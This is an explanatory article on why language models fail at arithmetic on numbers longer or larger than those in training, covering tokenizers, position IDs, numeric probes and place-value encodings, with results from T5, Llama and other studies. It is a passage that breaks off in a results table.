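# How language models handle numbers larger than those they were trained on, and what number encodings change

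## What it means for a model to handle unseen numbers

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It receives numbers as strings of digits among the words, and nothing in the basic design marks the string 702 as a quantity. Such models can still learn to add or compare numbers from examples, but what they learn tends to stop working at, or a little beyond, the largest numbers in those examples. Some researchers try to raise that limit by changing the number encoding, meaning the form in which the model receives digits or the vectors that represent them inside it.

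Addition is the usual test case because its rule is short and fully known, a program can generate as many problems and answers as needed, and the experimenter can control exactly which numbers appear in training.

### Tokens and embeddings

Before a model reads text, a separate program called the tokenizer usually cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads or writes in one step. Most common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into several, called subword tokens. The usual way to build the list of tokens is byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes in the context of arithmetic. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large text, adds the merged pair to the list, and repeats until the list reaches a preset size.

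That compresses text well, but it splits numbers based on how often their digits appeared together. According to Singh and Strouse, 710 may get its own token while 711 does not. *Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks* (2023) gives an example from RoBERTa, an older language model whose tokenizer keeps 520 whole but splits 521 into "5" and "21". *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) gives a clearer example, in which a tokenizer might split 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2". The two numbers differ by 100 and end in the same two digits, yet they share no tokens. A model would have to learn that a token sometimes covers one digit and sometimes two, and that numbers of the same length can be split in different places.

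Newer tokenizers are more regular. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) list two main policies in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*. The Qwen models and the early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every string of one, two or three digits. The numbers in 147 + 255 therefore become six tokens in a single-digit model and two in Llama 3, as *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) illustrates. Three-digit tokens bring back some of the old irregularity when the tokenizer groups digits from the left, as OpenAI's does. It splits 830208 into "830" and "208", so "830" counts thousands. With another zero at the end, the number splits into "830", "208" and "0", and "830" counts tens of thousands.

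The model converts each token into an embedding, a vector stored in a table and adjusted during training. All later computation uses these vectors, not the characters. The table has no built-in information that 154 is one more than 153, so the model can learn this relation only from the contexts in which the two tokens occur. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that these contexts are weak evidence, since many numbers are rare in training text and a few are very common.

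### Positions and place value

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes information between tokens by attention, an operation that lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at others. Plain attention ignores word order, so the model also needs a signal of each token's position. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) describes and then modifies one common solution, which gives the tokens consecutive integers called position IDs. Each ID has its own vector, the position embedding, which the model adds to the token's embedding or joins to it end to end. Other designs encode the distance between two tokens instead.

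Arithmetic needs each digit's place value, the power of ten that it counts, and neither signal provides it. Place value depends on how far a digit is from the right-hand end of its number. In "653 + 49 =", with one token per digit and position IDs starting at 1, the units digits 3 and 9 have IDs 3 and 6. If 49 becomes 149, the units digits have IDs 3 and 7. Adding a digit in front of 653 raises the ID of every token after it by one. So a digit's ID doesn't determine its place value, and the distance between digits with the same place value varies. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that a model in this situation has to find each digit's place by counting the digits to its right, and that this gets harder as numbers get longer.

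### Adding 653 and 49 column by column

Call the digits of the first number a_0, a_1, a_2 and so on, starting from the units, and those of the second b_0, b_1, b_2. Missing digits count as 0. Let c_i be the carry that enters column i, with c_0 = 0. School addition then consists of two formulas, applied to one column after another:

s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) mod 10

c_(i+1) = floor((a_i + b_i + c_i) / 10)

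Here "mod 10" keeps the last digit of the column's total, and "floor" rounds down, so the carry is 1 when the total is ten or more and 0 otherwise.

| Column | a_i | b_i | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units (i = 0) | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens (i = 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds (i = 2) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

To find that 653 + 49 = 702, a model has to identify the place of each digit, add digits of equal place, and carry where needed. Alignment errors and carrying errors produce quite different results. If the model shifts the 49 one column to the left, it computes 653 + 490 = 1143, and every digit is wrong. If it aligns the numbers correctly but drops the carry from the units column, it gets 692.

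*Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes a benchmark task that separates aligning digits from carrying. In this task, called "digit addition", the model adds each column and drops every carry, so 12345 and 34567 give 46802 (the true sum is 46912). A model that succeeds at this task but fails at ordinary addition can align digits but has trouble with carrying.

In column addition, only the carry links distant digits. A column whose two digits sum to 8 or less never produces a carry, and one whose digits sum to 10 or more always does. A column whose digits sum to exactly 9 produces a carry only if it receives one, as *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) sets out. In 653 + 49, the tens digits sum to 9, so the hundreds digit of the answer depends on the units. With a long run of such columns, one units digit can affect digits across the whole answer.

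This matters more because language models write from left to right. The first digit of the answer may depend on every column, but the model has to produce it before the others. For example, 653 + 46 = 699, but 653 + 47 = 700. Raising the last digit of the second number by one changes all three digits of the answer. Some of the encodings in later sections therefore write the units digit first.

### Exact match

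Most experiments on long addition score by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. This is much harsher than per-digit accuracy, the share of digits that are right. If each digit is right with probability q, independently of the others, an n-digit answer is right with probability q^n. With q = 0.99, a model would get 97% of three-digit answers right, 82% of twenty-digit answers and about 37% of hundred-digit answers. It would need a per-digit accuracy of about 99.95% to get 95% of hundred-digit answers right.

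A slow decline in exact match as numbers get longer therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the rule. The model may be making mistakes at the same rate per digit, with more digits to get wrong. *Goat* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored almost zero by exact match on tasks with large numbers, although many of its wrong answers had most of the digits right. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues more generally that a sudden jump in a model's measured ability can come from using an all-or-nothing score.

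Treating errors in different digits as independent is a simplification. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that it works fairly well for wrong carries next to columns that sum to 9 or 10. Such columns make up about a fifth of all columns in random problems. But misaligning a number makes many digits wrong at once.

Yang and colleagues report two less strict scores alongside exact match. Their "digit match" aligns the model's answer with the correct one and counts the matching digits, and their "dlength" counts how many digits too many or too few the answer has. When the correct answer is 31415.92653582 and the model writes 425.925535321, exact match is 0, digit match is 8 out of 13, or 0.62, and dlength is 3. The digit match is fairly high even though the answer is too small by a factor of more than seventy. Such scores help locate an error but are a poor guide to whether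 a model can add. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, chose exact match on the whole answer because digit-level scores can hide errors that occur together.

### Three kinds of unseen number

Suppose a model learns addition from examples in which both numbers lie between 0 and 500, with some values left out at random. A number can then be new to the model in three ways.

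- 347, if it is one of the values left out, is a new value inside the training range. Correct behaviour here is interpolation.
- 812 lies outside the range but has three digits, like most of the training numbers. Correct behaviour here is extrapolation.
- 4096 has more digits than any training number. Correct behaviour here is also extrapolation, of the kind called length generalisation.

Interpolation is the easiest case. In an unseen number such as 347, each digit has appeared in its place many times in other numbers, and only the combination is new. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, shows that a lookup table can pass a test of this kind. He took all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, set aside a random fifth, and built the table from the single-column steps in the rest. Each entry maps two digits and an incoming carry to one digit and an outgoing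 carry. The table solved every held-out sum, but it solved none when the split instead kept sustained carrying out of the training set. Networks can still be slow to learn interpolation. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) describes how small transformers often fit their training examples long before they get held-out ones right.

No training example added a number with an 8 in the hundreds place, as 812 has, and only 500 + 500 produced a carry out of the hundreds column. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) found this limit in a simpler task in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*. They trained a small network to recover a number's value from its embedding, using a random 80% of the integers from −500 to 500. The network recovered values inside that range accurately but failed on larger ones, even though the numbers from 501 to 999 have three digits, like those from 100 to 500.

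A number like 4096 also has a thousands place, which no training number had. The problem may use position IDs that never came up in training, digits of the same place value are at unfamiliar distances from each other, carries can run further, and the answer is longer. Barman and colleagues point out that the rule of addition has not changed, and they connect this to an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their sums fit addition, but they fit equally well with "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. A network's training sums are likewise compatible with endlessly many continuations beyond the training range. Which continuation the network follows depends on other things, such as its architecture and how its input encodes numbers, which is why we might expect an encoding to matter.

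A model can do well on sums in the format it was trained on and fail almost completely when the format is one digit wider. Shintani also trained a very small GPT-style transformer on all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, in the form 49+07=056. These sums include all 200 single-column steps that longer additions need. The model's exact-match score was 0.92 on this format. It fell to 0.0008 on the same sums with one more leading zero, such as 049+007=0056, and to 0.0002 on true three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds. Adding the wider layout to the training data raised the score on that layout to 0.44, but the score on those three-digit sums stayed at zero. The network had a single layer and vectors of only 16 numbers, so the size of the drop may not transfer to larger models. But a column rule missing from the training data can't explain the failure.

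A network can learn something that looks like carrying and still fail on longer numbers. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) examined small transformers that add three-digit numbers perfectly. He found separate parts that add the digits in each column, decide where a carry has to go, and add it. These parts did not work on longer numbers until he mixed a tiny set of longer sums into the training data or trained the model further.

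The accuracy of larger pretrained models also drops sharply beyond the lengths they were trained on. Nogueira and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, a text-to-text model from Google, with between 220 million and 3 billion parameters. When training and test both went up to 60 digits, all three added with an accuracy of at least 0.999. When training stopped at 15 digits, all three scored zero on 20-digit numbers. In Barman and colleagues' experiments, Lucie-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on sums of up to 30 digits written as ordinary text and got 98.6% of new sums in that range right. It got 13.6% right at 31 and 32 digits, and 2.3% at 33 and 34. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 76% on numbers of up to 20 digits to zero at 21 and 22. The strictness of exact-match scoring doesn't explain that drop, because a constant error rate per digit would have left more than half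 of the 22-digit answers right.

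## How ordinary models represent numbers, and how they fail outside the range

Training on text leaves a good deal of numerical information in a model's vectors, even though nothing in an embedding table marks one number as larger than another. Researchers usually look for this information with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some property of a number from those vectors. If the probe also works on numbers it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain the property in some regular form.

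### The 2019 probes

Wallace and colleagues tested NAQANet, a reading-comprehension model that in 2019 had the best score on DROP, a benchmark whose questions require counting, sorting or comparing numbers in a passage. NAQANet had no component for magnitude, yet it did well on questions about which of two quantities was larger. The researchers then added the same random integer to every number in a passage, or multiplied every number by the same random integer, which kept the numbers in order. On questions about the largest or smallest quantity, the model's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 67.7 with the original numbers. It fell to 64.1 when the added integer was from 1 to 20, to 40.4 when it was from 21 to 100, and to 39.3 when the numbers were multiplied by an integer from 2 to 10.

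Wallace and colleagues trained probes on several types of embeddings to find out whether the embeddings were the cause. GloVe and word2vec give each word or number one vector, based on the words that occur near it. BERT, an early transformer, splits numbers into subword tokens. ELMo builds its vectors from characters. The researchers also trained two character-based networks, Char-CNN and Char-LSTM, together with the probe. The three probing tasks were decoding a number's value, adding two numbers, and picking the largest of five numbers of similar size.

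Inside the training range, all of these embeddings did far better than random vectors. On held-out integers between 0 and 999, the root-mean-square decoding error was about 5 for Char-CNN, 14 for GloVe and 29 for BERT, compared with 293 for random vectors.

In a test on numbers up to ±2000, decoding failed outside the training range of −500 to 500 for every type of embedding. With BERT, the predictions for larger numbers mostly stayed near the highest training value, while with word2vec they fell almost steadily as the true number rose. Addition also failed outside the range. Picking the largest number worked better, but only for embeddings built from characters. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on integers from 0 to 150; guessing would score 0.20.

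| Embedding | Tested on 151–160 | Tested on 151–180 | Tested on 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Char-LSTM | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Char-CNN | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ELMo | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GloVe | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| BERT | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| word2vec | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

A character-based network can reuse what it learned about the digits of 63 when it processes 163, while GloVe stores the two numbers as unrelated table entries. The test was also fairly easy, because nearly all the test numbers have a 1 in the hundreds place, as the training numbers from 100 to 150 do, and every tens digit had occurred in smaller training numbers.

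Char-CNN's performance also depended on how the software padded short numbers to equal length. Padding on the right puts the hundreds digit of 110 in the same position as the tens digit of 11. Wallace and colleagues found that the network learned faster and generalised much better with padding on the left, which lines up the digits by place value.

Better embeddings alone may not be enough. Even when Wallace and colleagues used each number's value as its embedding, the probes had trouble with large ranges. They picked the largest of five numbers between 0 and 9999 only 68% of the time, compared with 88% with Char-CNN.

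Adding larger numbers to the training data helped NAQANet. For each comparison question and each question about a largest or smallest quantity, Wallace and colleagues added a copy in which they multiplied the passage's numbers by an integer from 1 to 10 and then added a number up to 20. In the test passages, they multiplied by 11 to 20 and added 21 to 40. The extra data doubled the F1 score on questions about the largest or smallest quantity in these passages. Some of that gain is probably interpolation, because the two sets of numbers overlap. For example, 54 can appear in the test as 3 × 11 + 21 and in training as 10 × 5 + 4.

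### Magnitude along a line

Later language models also contain a rough measure of magnitude. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits and fitted linear probes to the vectors at each layer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, so it can only detect a quantity that changes steadily along some direction. The probes predicted the logarithm of each number because the raw values spanned too many orders of magnitude.

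The predictions correlated closely with the true logarithms from the first layer on, but at that layer they mostly reflected how many digits a number had. The middle layers were more precise. The direction also affected the output. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the vectors along it in six consecutive layers of Mistral 7B, the model gave a larger sum 73% of the time.

This measure is too coarse for exact arithmetic. At every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number. For a number near 5 billion, 1% either way is a range 100 million wide. Getting the units digit right would require a relative error of about one part in ten billion.

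In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used probes to recover numbers from Mistral 7B, with a median error of 2.3% on simple generated questions and 19% on scientific papers. Probes trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa, so what they learned depended partly on how the numbers were written. *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) found that linear models recover numbers well overall, but less well when the numbers have more decimal places or include both positive and negative values.

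A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered 50% to 70% of these questions correctly, while a linear classifier could predict the right answer from their vectors more than 90% of the time. Further training on this task (fine-tuning) raised the models' average from 57% to 92%. When the fine-tuning also rewarded vectors from which the classifier could predict the answer, the average rose to 95%.

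### Digits on circles

In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) argue that a small transformer they trained on binary numbers from 0 to 127 calculates with these magnitudes. On their account, the network turns each number's digits into a value, computes the result as a smooth function of the two values, and turns that result back into digits.

Levy and Geva (2024) point out in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that such a model should make errors close to the right answer. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, noise in the value would give answers like 831 or 834, but large language models are more likely to answer 633 or 823, with one digit wrong. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. When it compared pairs of numbers that differed in a single digit, it was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed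 in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds, although a difference in the hundreds is far larger. The small binary network may still work as Maltoni and Ferrara describe, since it is a very different model.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues also suggests that models represent digits separately. While Mistral 7B added 5678 and 1234, they replaced its vectors at one digit with those it had for 9999. Replacing the vectors at the 5 changed the answer from 6912 to 10912, which is 9678 + 1234. Replacing those at the 8 changed it to 6913.

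Levy and Geva looked for the digits directly, using probes that map a digit t to a point on a circle:

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The ten digits are spaced evenly around the circle, with 9 next to 0. The probe predicts a point from the model's vector, and the angle of that point gives the digit. One probe for each place recovers the whole number. The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers up to 2000 and tested on the other 200. They got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases the accuracy was below 20%, and a probe that used a single circle for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so nothing in its input splits 375 into three digits, and the model has learned those digits from text.

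Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 uses the circles by moving a vector to the opposite side of the circle, which should change the digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. The model output the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a number close to it in about half of cases. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time. So the circles affect the answer, but the model may well represent the number in other ways too.

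### Waves across the number tokens

The same structure appears in the embedding table, before the model has processed any text. Take the embeddings of the tokens 0 to 999 in order. Each entry of the vector then gives a series of 1,000 values, which a Fourier transform splits into waves:

F(k/N) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πi·kn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1

Here e(n) is the embedding of the number n, and N = 1000. If F is unusually large at frequency 1/T, the embeddings contain a wave that repeats every T numbers. A wave with period 10 repeats with the units digit.

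Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including older word embeddings. The same peaks appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because round numbers are common. A peak alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful. They also tested whether a linear probe could read the remainder when n is divided by T, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect accuracy). A transformer with 300 million parameters scored 96 for T = 2 and 85 for T = 10. An LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text had a stronger peak at period 10 but scored no better than chance.

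They explain this by writing n as r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts complete blocks of T numbers. The embedding is then e(n) = Ar + Bm. A sets how far apart the average embeddings of different remainders are, which determines the height of the peak. B spreads out the embeddings that share a remainder. If B is large, the groups overlap too much for a linear probe to separate them, but the peak is as high as before. In another test, they replaced each number in the training text with a random one while keeping the overall frequencies. The peaks remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance, so a usable code has to come from the contexts in which numbers occur.

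When models learn a usable code for numbers, it can be very accurate. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe that identifies a number from its token's embedding. The probe uses a fixed table of 1,000 rows, in which row i contains sines and cosines of i at many frequencies. Two learned matrices make the embedding and the table comparable, and the probe picks the row that matches best. It identified held-out tokens almost perfectly in nearly all of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, and did better than linear probes in all of them.

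The code is also much the same across model families. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from these three families in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. A probe trained on one middle layer of a model usually worked on that model's other middle layers.

OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Kadlčík and colleagues found little of the wave pattern in its number embeddings, and their probe did poorly on them. Yet the model made errors on only 0.05% of additions with numbers below 500 and 0.37% of subtractions with numbers below 1,000. A model can evidently do arithmetic well in this range without a clear wave code in its embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, so their finding of a shared code doesn't cover OLMo 2 32B.

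In other models, correcting the code reduces errors somewhat. In Llama 3 1B, the probe decoded four tokens incorrectly: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted only those four embeddings until the probe decoded them correctly. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%.

Štefánik and colleagues changed the vectors inside the model when it was about to give a wrong answer, moving them towards the wave pattern of the correct one. This fixed up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. The result shows that the wave pattern influences what the model writes, but the method isn't a practical remedy because it requires knowing the answer in advance.

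### What a code for 0 to 999 leaves out

The tests on embedding tables cover only the tokens from 0 to 999, so they measure interpolation. The table in Kadlčík and colleagues' probe has 1,000 rows, so the probe cannot output 1000. A wave code also repeats, because a wave with period T has the same value at n and n + T. If all the periods divide 1,000, then 702 and 1702 get the same code. FoNE, a single-number embedding described in a later section, addresses this by using waves for every place value.

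Models receive longer numbers in pieces, and the same token, like the "830" in the earlier example, can stand for thousands in one number and tens of thousands in another. Even a perfectly accurate embedding of "830" doesn't specify which, so the model has to work it out from the surrounding tokens.

Some good results on longer numbers don't test this. Fu and colleagues report that probes can read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from numbers of several tokens. But these remainders depend only on the number's last digit, which is always in its last token.

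Štefánik and colleagues ran a more demanding test with numbers of two to six tokens in news text. They tried to recover every token of a number from a small Llama model's vectors at the number's last token. Their probe identified the second-to-last token 99% of the time, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for a token five places back. Attention can still draw on the earlier digits through the vectors at their own positions. But the vectors at the end of a long number don't seem to contain the whole number the way an embedding contains 702.

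### Addition with the last digits cut off

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, examined what models write when numbers are too long for them. They trained Pythia, a family of open language models, to add numbers of up to ten digits, using tokens of one, two or three digits. Some models were already pretrained on ordinary text, and others started from random weights.

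A pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters got none of 5,000 sums right when one of the numbers had 11 to 15 digits. Pretrained models often ignored the digits beyond the trained length and added the rest, which Zhou and colleagues call truncated addition. The table gives some of their examples.

| Digits per token | Problem | Correct sum | Model's answer | How the answer arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
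| 1 | 83186863480 + 3 | 83186863483 | 8318686351 | 8318686348 + 3 |
| 1 | 39682995318 + 2 | 39682995320 | 3968299534 | 3968299531 + 2, plus a carry of 1 |
| 2 | 16347531081 + 2 | 16347531083 | 16347531283 | 2 added to each of the last two tokens |
| 3 | 8172938472837 + 494 | 8172938473331 | 8172938966 | 8172938472 + 494 |

In the second example, the model left the final 8 out of the answer but still added a carry, which can only have come from 8 + 2. So it had processed the eleventh digit to some extent. Models trained from random weights rarely truncated this way. One of them answered 26350789807 + 1 with 2635079091, as if it had dropped the final 7 and added 1 in three places.

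Zhou and colleagues identify alignment as the main obstacle for models trained from random weights, which could not match up the right tokens at lengths that were not in their training data. The pretrained models seemed to make better use of position. The researchers found these patterns by reading individual answers, so they can't say how common each one is.

Accuracy depended on a number's length in tokens, not in digits. With three digits per token, the ten-digit training numbers and eleven-digit numbers both took up four tokens. A pretrained model added eleven-digit numbers to numbers of one to eight digits with 90% accuracy. Once a number needed a fifth token, accuracy quickly fell to zero.

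Multiplication went slightly better. A pretrained model correctly multiplied 92985744447, also an eleven-digit number, by 6. This may be because training had already included long answers, since multiplying two ten-digit numbers gives up to twenty digits.

Larger models also misalign numbers. Bie and colleagues classified the addition errors of three leading models from 2025. Misaligned numbers and wrong carries where a column sums to 9 or 10 together made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The frequency of misalignment often rose and fell in a regular cycle as the numbers got longer. They suggest that tokens of several digits may be the cause, since the way a number divides into tokens follows the same kind of cycle.

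### Several faults behind one score

A model can score zero for more than one reason. Shintani's very small transformers, trained only on sums of numbers below 100, failed when the format became one digit wider. He tried simplified versions of three position signals designed for arithmetic, but exact match stayed near zero with all of them. So he added examples in the wider format, then removed the remaining faults one at a time in the same way, checking what still went wrong after each change.

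Shintani attributes the remaining failure on three-digit sums to the model treating the hundreds digit of the answer as a carry flag. This rule fits all of the training data, because when both numbers are below 100, the hundreds digit is 1 if the tens column produces a carry, as in 067+058=0125, and 0 otherwise. Training on examples aimed at this mistake made the model favour the true digit, while training on the same amount of extra data from the old range did not.

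Exact match was still below 0.05. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the model now got the first two digits of the answer right 69% of the time, but the other two digits were also both right in only 5% of those cases. Shintani concludes that the model could not yet combine the correct upper digits with the correct lower ones. Extra examples that taught only the upper digits hardly helped. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the right upper digits raised exact match to between 0.54 and 0.70, depending on the carries, compared with 0.31 to 0.42 for a control group.

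In a somewhat larger, two-layer model, most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit. It tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry, and too high when it did. Examples aimed at this error raised exact match on the hardest sums, those with a four-digit result, from 0.66 to 0.82.

Most of these repairs teach the model about the new range, so the final scores don't measure extrapolation from two-digit sums. The order of the faults may also differ in larger models. But in a case like this, a new encoding that fixes digit alignment could leave exact-match accuracy at zero because the carry fault remains.

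### A digit withheld from training

Longer numbers usually consist of familiar digits in new places. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested a case in which the digit itself is new. They trained GPT-2-sized models (124 million parameters) on short sums and differences of single digits, such as 4+9-8+8=13. Zero never appeared in a problem or as a complete answer, only as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20.

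None of the models could then handle problems with zero. Pretraining on English text did not help, and two pretrained models with about a billion parameters also failed when Zeng and colleagues gave them new tokens for the digits. But when 64 of the 10,000 training problems involved zero, a model pretrained on text with numbers and mathematical symbols removed got more than 60% of the test problems right. With 1,024, it got more than 90%. Models without this pretraining needed about twice as many such problems to reach the same accuracy.

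Zeng and colleagues then withheld each of the other digits in turn. The models did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range and worst when it was 0 or 9. When the researchers repeated the experiment in base 8, the hardest digits were 0 and 7. They suggest that this is because the models interpolate. A model can infer how a missing 5 behaves from the digits on either side of it, but 0 and 9 have a neighbour on only one side. In line with this, the learned embedding of a withheld middle digit was similar to more of the other digits' embeddings than the embedding of 0 or 9 was.

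That evidence is only a correlation, and the digits differ in other ways. The authors point out that 9 has a special role in carrying, and that 1 is difficult partly because it is so often the first digit of a two-digit answer. The finding still matters for encodings that add new tokens, because a place marker for ten thousands that never occurs in training is also an unknown token at the end of a sequence, with known neighbours on only one side.

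## Place-value words between digits

The most direct way to give a model a digit's place value is to write it in the text beside the digit. Nogueira and colleagues tried this with T5 and compared it with several other ways of writing the same numbers. A program generated questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?" and rewrote the numbers in the chosen form. The model learned to answer in the same form. Only the text changed, not the architecture, so differences in accuracy come from how the numbers were written.

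### Seven ways to write 832

| Form | 832 | What the text shows directly | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal | 832 | The digits, but often several to a token | How many digits each token covers, and their places |
| Character | 8 3 2 | Each digit separately | Each digit's place, by counting the digits to its right |
| Fixed-character | 0 8 3 2 | Each digit, in numbers of equal length | Which position in the question belongs to which place |
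| Underscore | 8_3_2 | Each digit, with a separator | Each digit's place, by counting the underscores to its right |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | The names of some places | The digits inside words like "thirty" and "twelve" |
| 10-based | 8 100 3 10 2 | Each digit and its place (the units digit has no marker) | Nothing about place |
| 10e-based | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Each digit and its place | Nothing about place |

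The fixed-character form pads every number with zeros to a length chosen in advance. If that length is four, 32 becomes 0 0 3 2, and the units digits are always at the same two positions in the question. However, a five-digit number does not fit this layout.

Underscores give the model something to count, but they are all identical. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) points out that commas have the same weakness. They group the digits, but the model still has to infer from position whether "123" stands for 123, 123,000 or 123,000,000.

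The same number word can name more than one place. "Hundred" can occur five times in a fifteen-digit number, once in each group of three digits, so the model has to find the "thousand" or "million" that goes with it.

The 10-based and 10e-based forms contain the same information. In the 10e-based form, 10e2 means 10², or 100 (in most programming languages it would mean 1,000). The markers in a 60-digit number take up 1,829 characters in the 10-based form and 290 in the 10e-based form, so Nogueira and colleagues used the shorter one in their later experiments.

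### Accuracy with 1,000 examples

In the main test, Nogueira and colleagues trained T5-220M, which has 220 million parameters, on 1,000 additions. They repeated this with five different training sets and averaged the results. The maximum number of digits was the same in training and testing, so the test measures interpolation.

In decimal form, the model barely learned to add two-digit numbers, and its accuracy was zero from five digits on. The character and underscore forms did much better on short numbers, but their accuracy declined steadily to zero at 15 digits. The fixed-character form was more accurate than either beyond 12 digits, with about 20% at 15. With number words, accuracy stayed between 40% and 60% from 5 to 15 digits, then collapsed by 20. The two forms with a marker for each place stayed close to 100% up to 15 digits.

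This order fits how much counting each form requires of the model. Separating the digits removes the irregular tokens, which is enough for short numbers, but for longer ones the model also needs each digit's place. The result for number words is harder to interpret because T5 was pretrained on a great deal of English. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the pretraining text may have included numbers of up to 15 digits written in words, but hardly any of 20 digits or more.

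Pretraining also mattered for the forms with markers. In another test with 1,000 examples, pretrained T5-220M added 15-digit numbers in 10e-based form with 0.993 accuracy, while the same network trained from random weights scored zero. The pretrained model still reached 0.976 in base 19, where it is unlikely to have seen many sums before, so pretraining seems to help in some way other than supplying memorised sums.

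Nogueira and colleagues also tried encoding place value in the position signal of small transformers without pretraining, using numbers of two to nine digits. They divided the position vector into as many blocks as the number had digits. For each digit, they set one block to 1 and the rest to 0. These networks failed to learn addition with the standard position signal and did better with the block code. With the same position signal, the 10e-based form still gave the best results. But a block's size and location depend on the number's length, so the units digit gets a different code in a three-digit number than in a two-digit one. Later position codes for arithmetic avoid this problem.

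### With more data, most forms catch up

The forms differ most when training examples are scarce. Nogueira and colleagues trained T5-220M to add numbers of up to 30 digits, using between 1,000 and 10 million examples. With 1,000 or 10,000 examples, the 10e-based form was the most accurate, followed by 10-based, words, underscore, character and decimal. With 10 million, every form was more than 99.9% accurate except decimal, which had 2.1% errors.

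Within the training range, then, much of the gain from place markers is in data efficiency. A model can learn to find a digit's place by itself, but it needs far more examples to do so. (It also got more training in total, since it went through the 1,000 examples 200 times and through the 10 million once, which is fifty times as many sums.)

*Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) found a similar gain in speed. OLMo 2, like Llama 3, has one token for each number up to 999. A model with one token per digit reached 90% accuracy on problems with numbers from 10 to 99 in less than a sixth of the training that whole-number tokens required. Training the vectors of the whole-number tokens towards a shape that encodes their digits gave the same speed-up, but a shape that encodes only how many digits a number has did not help.

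### From 50 digits to 60

To test extrapolation, which the results above do not cover, Nogueira and colleagues trained four sizes of T5 on numbers of up to 50 digits in 10e-based form and tested them on numbers of up to 60 digits, about 90% of which had exactly 60. The table gives exact-match accuracy. In the reversed format, the model writes the units digit of the answer first.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Addition, reversed | Subtraction, reversed |
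|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-60M | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| T5-220M | 0.862 | 0.641 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
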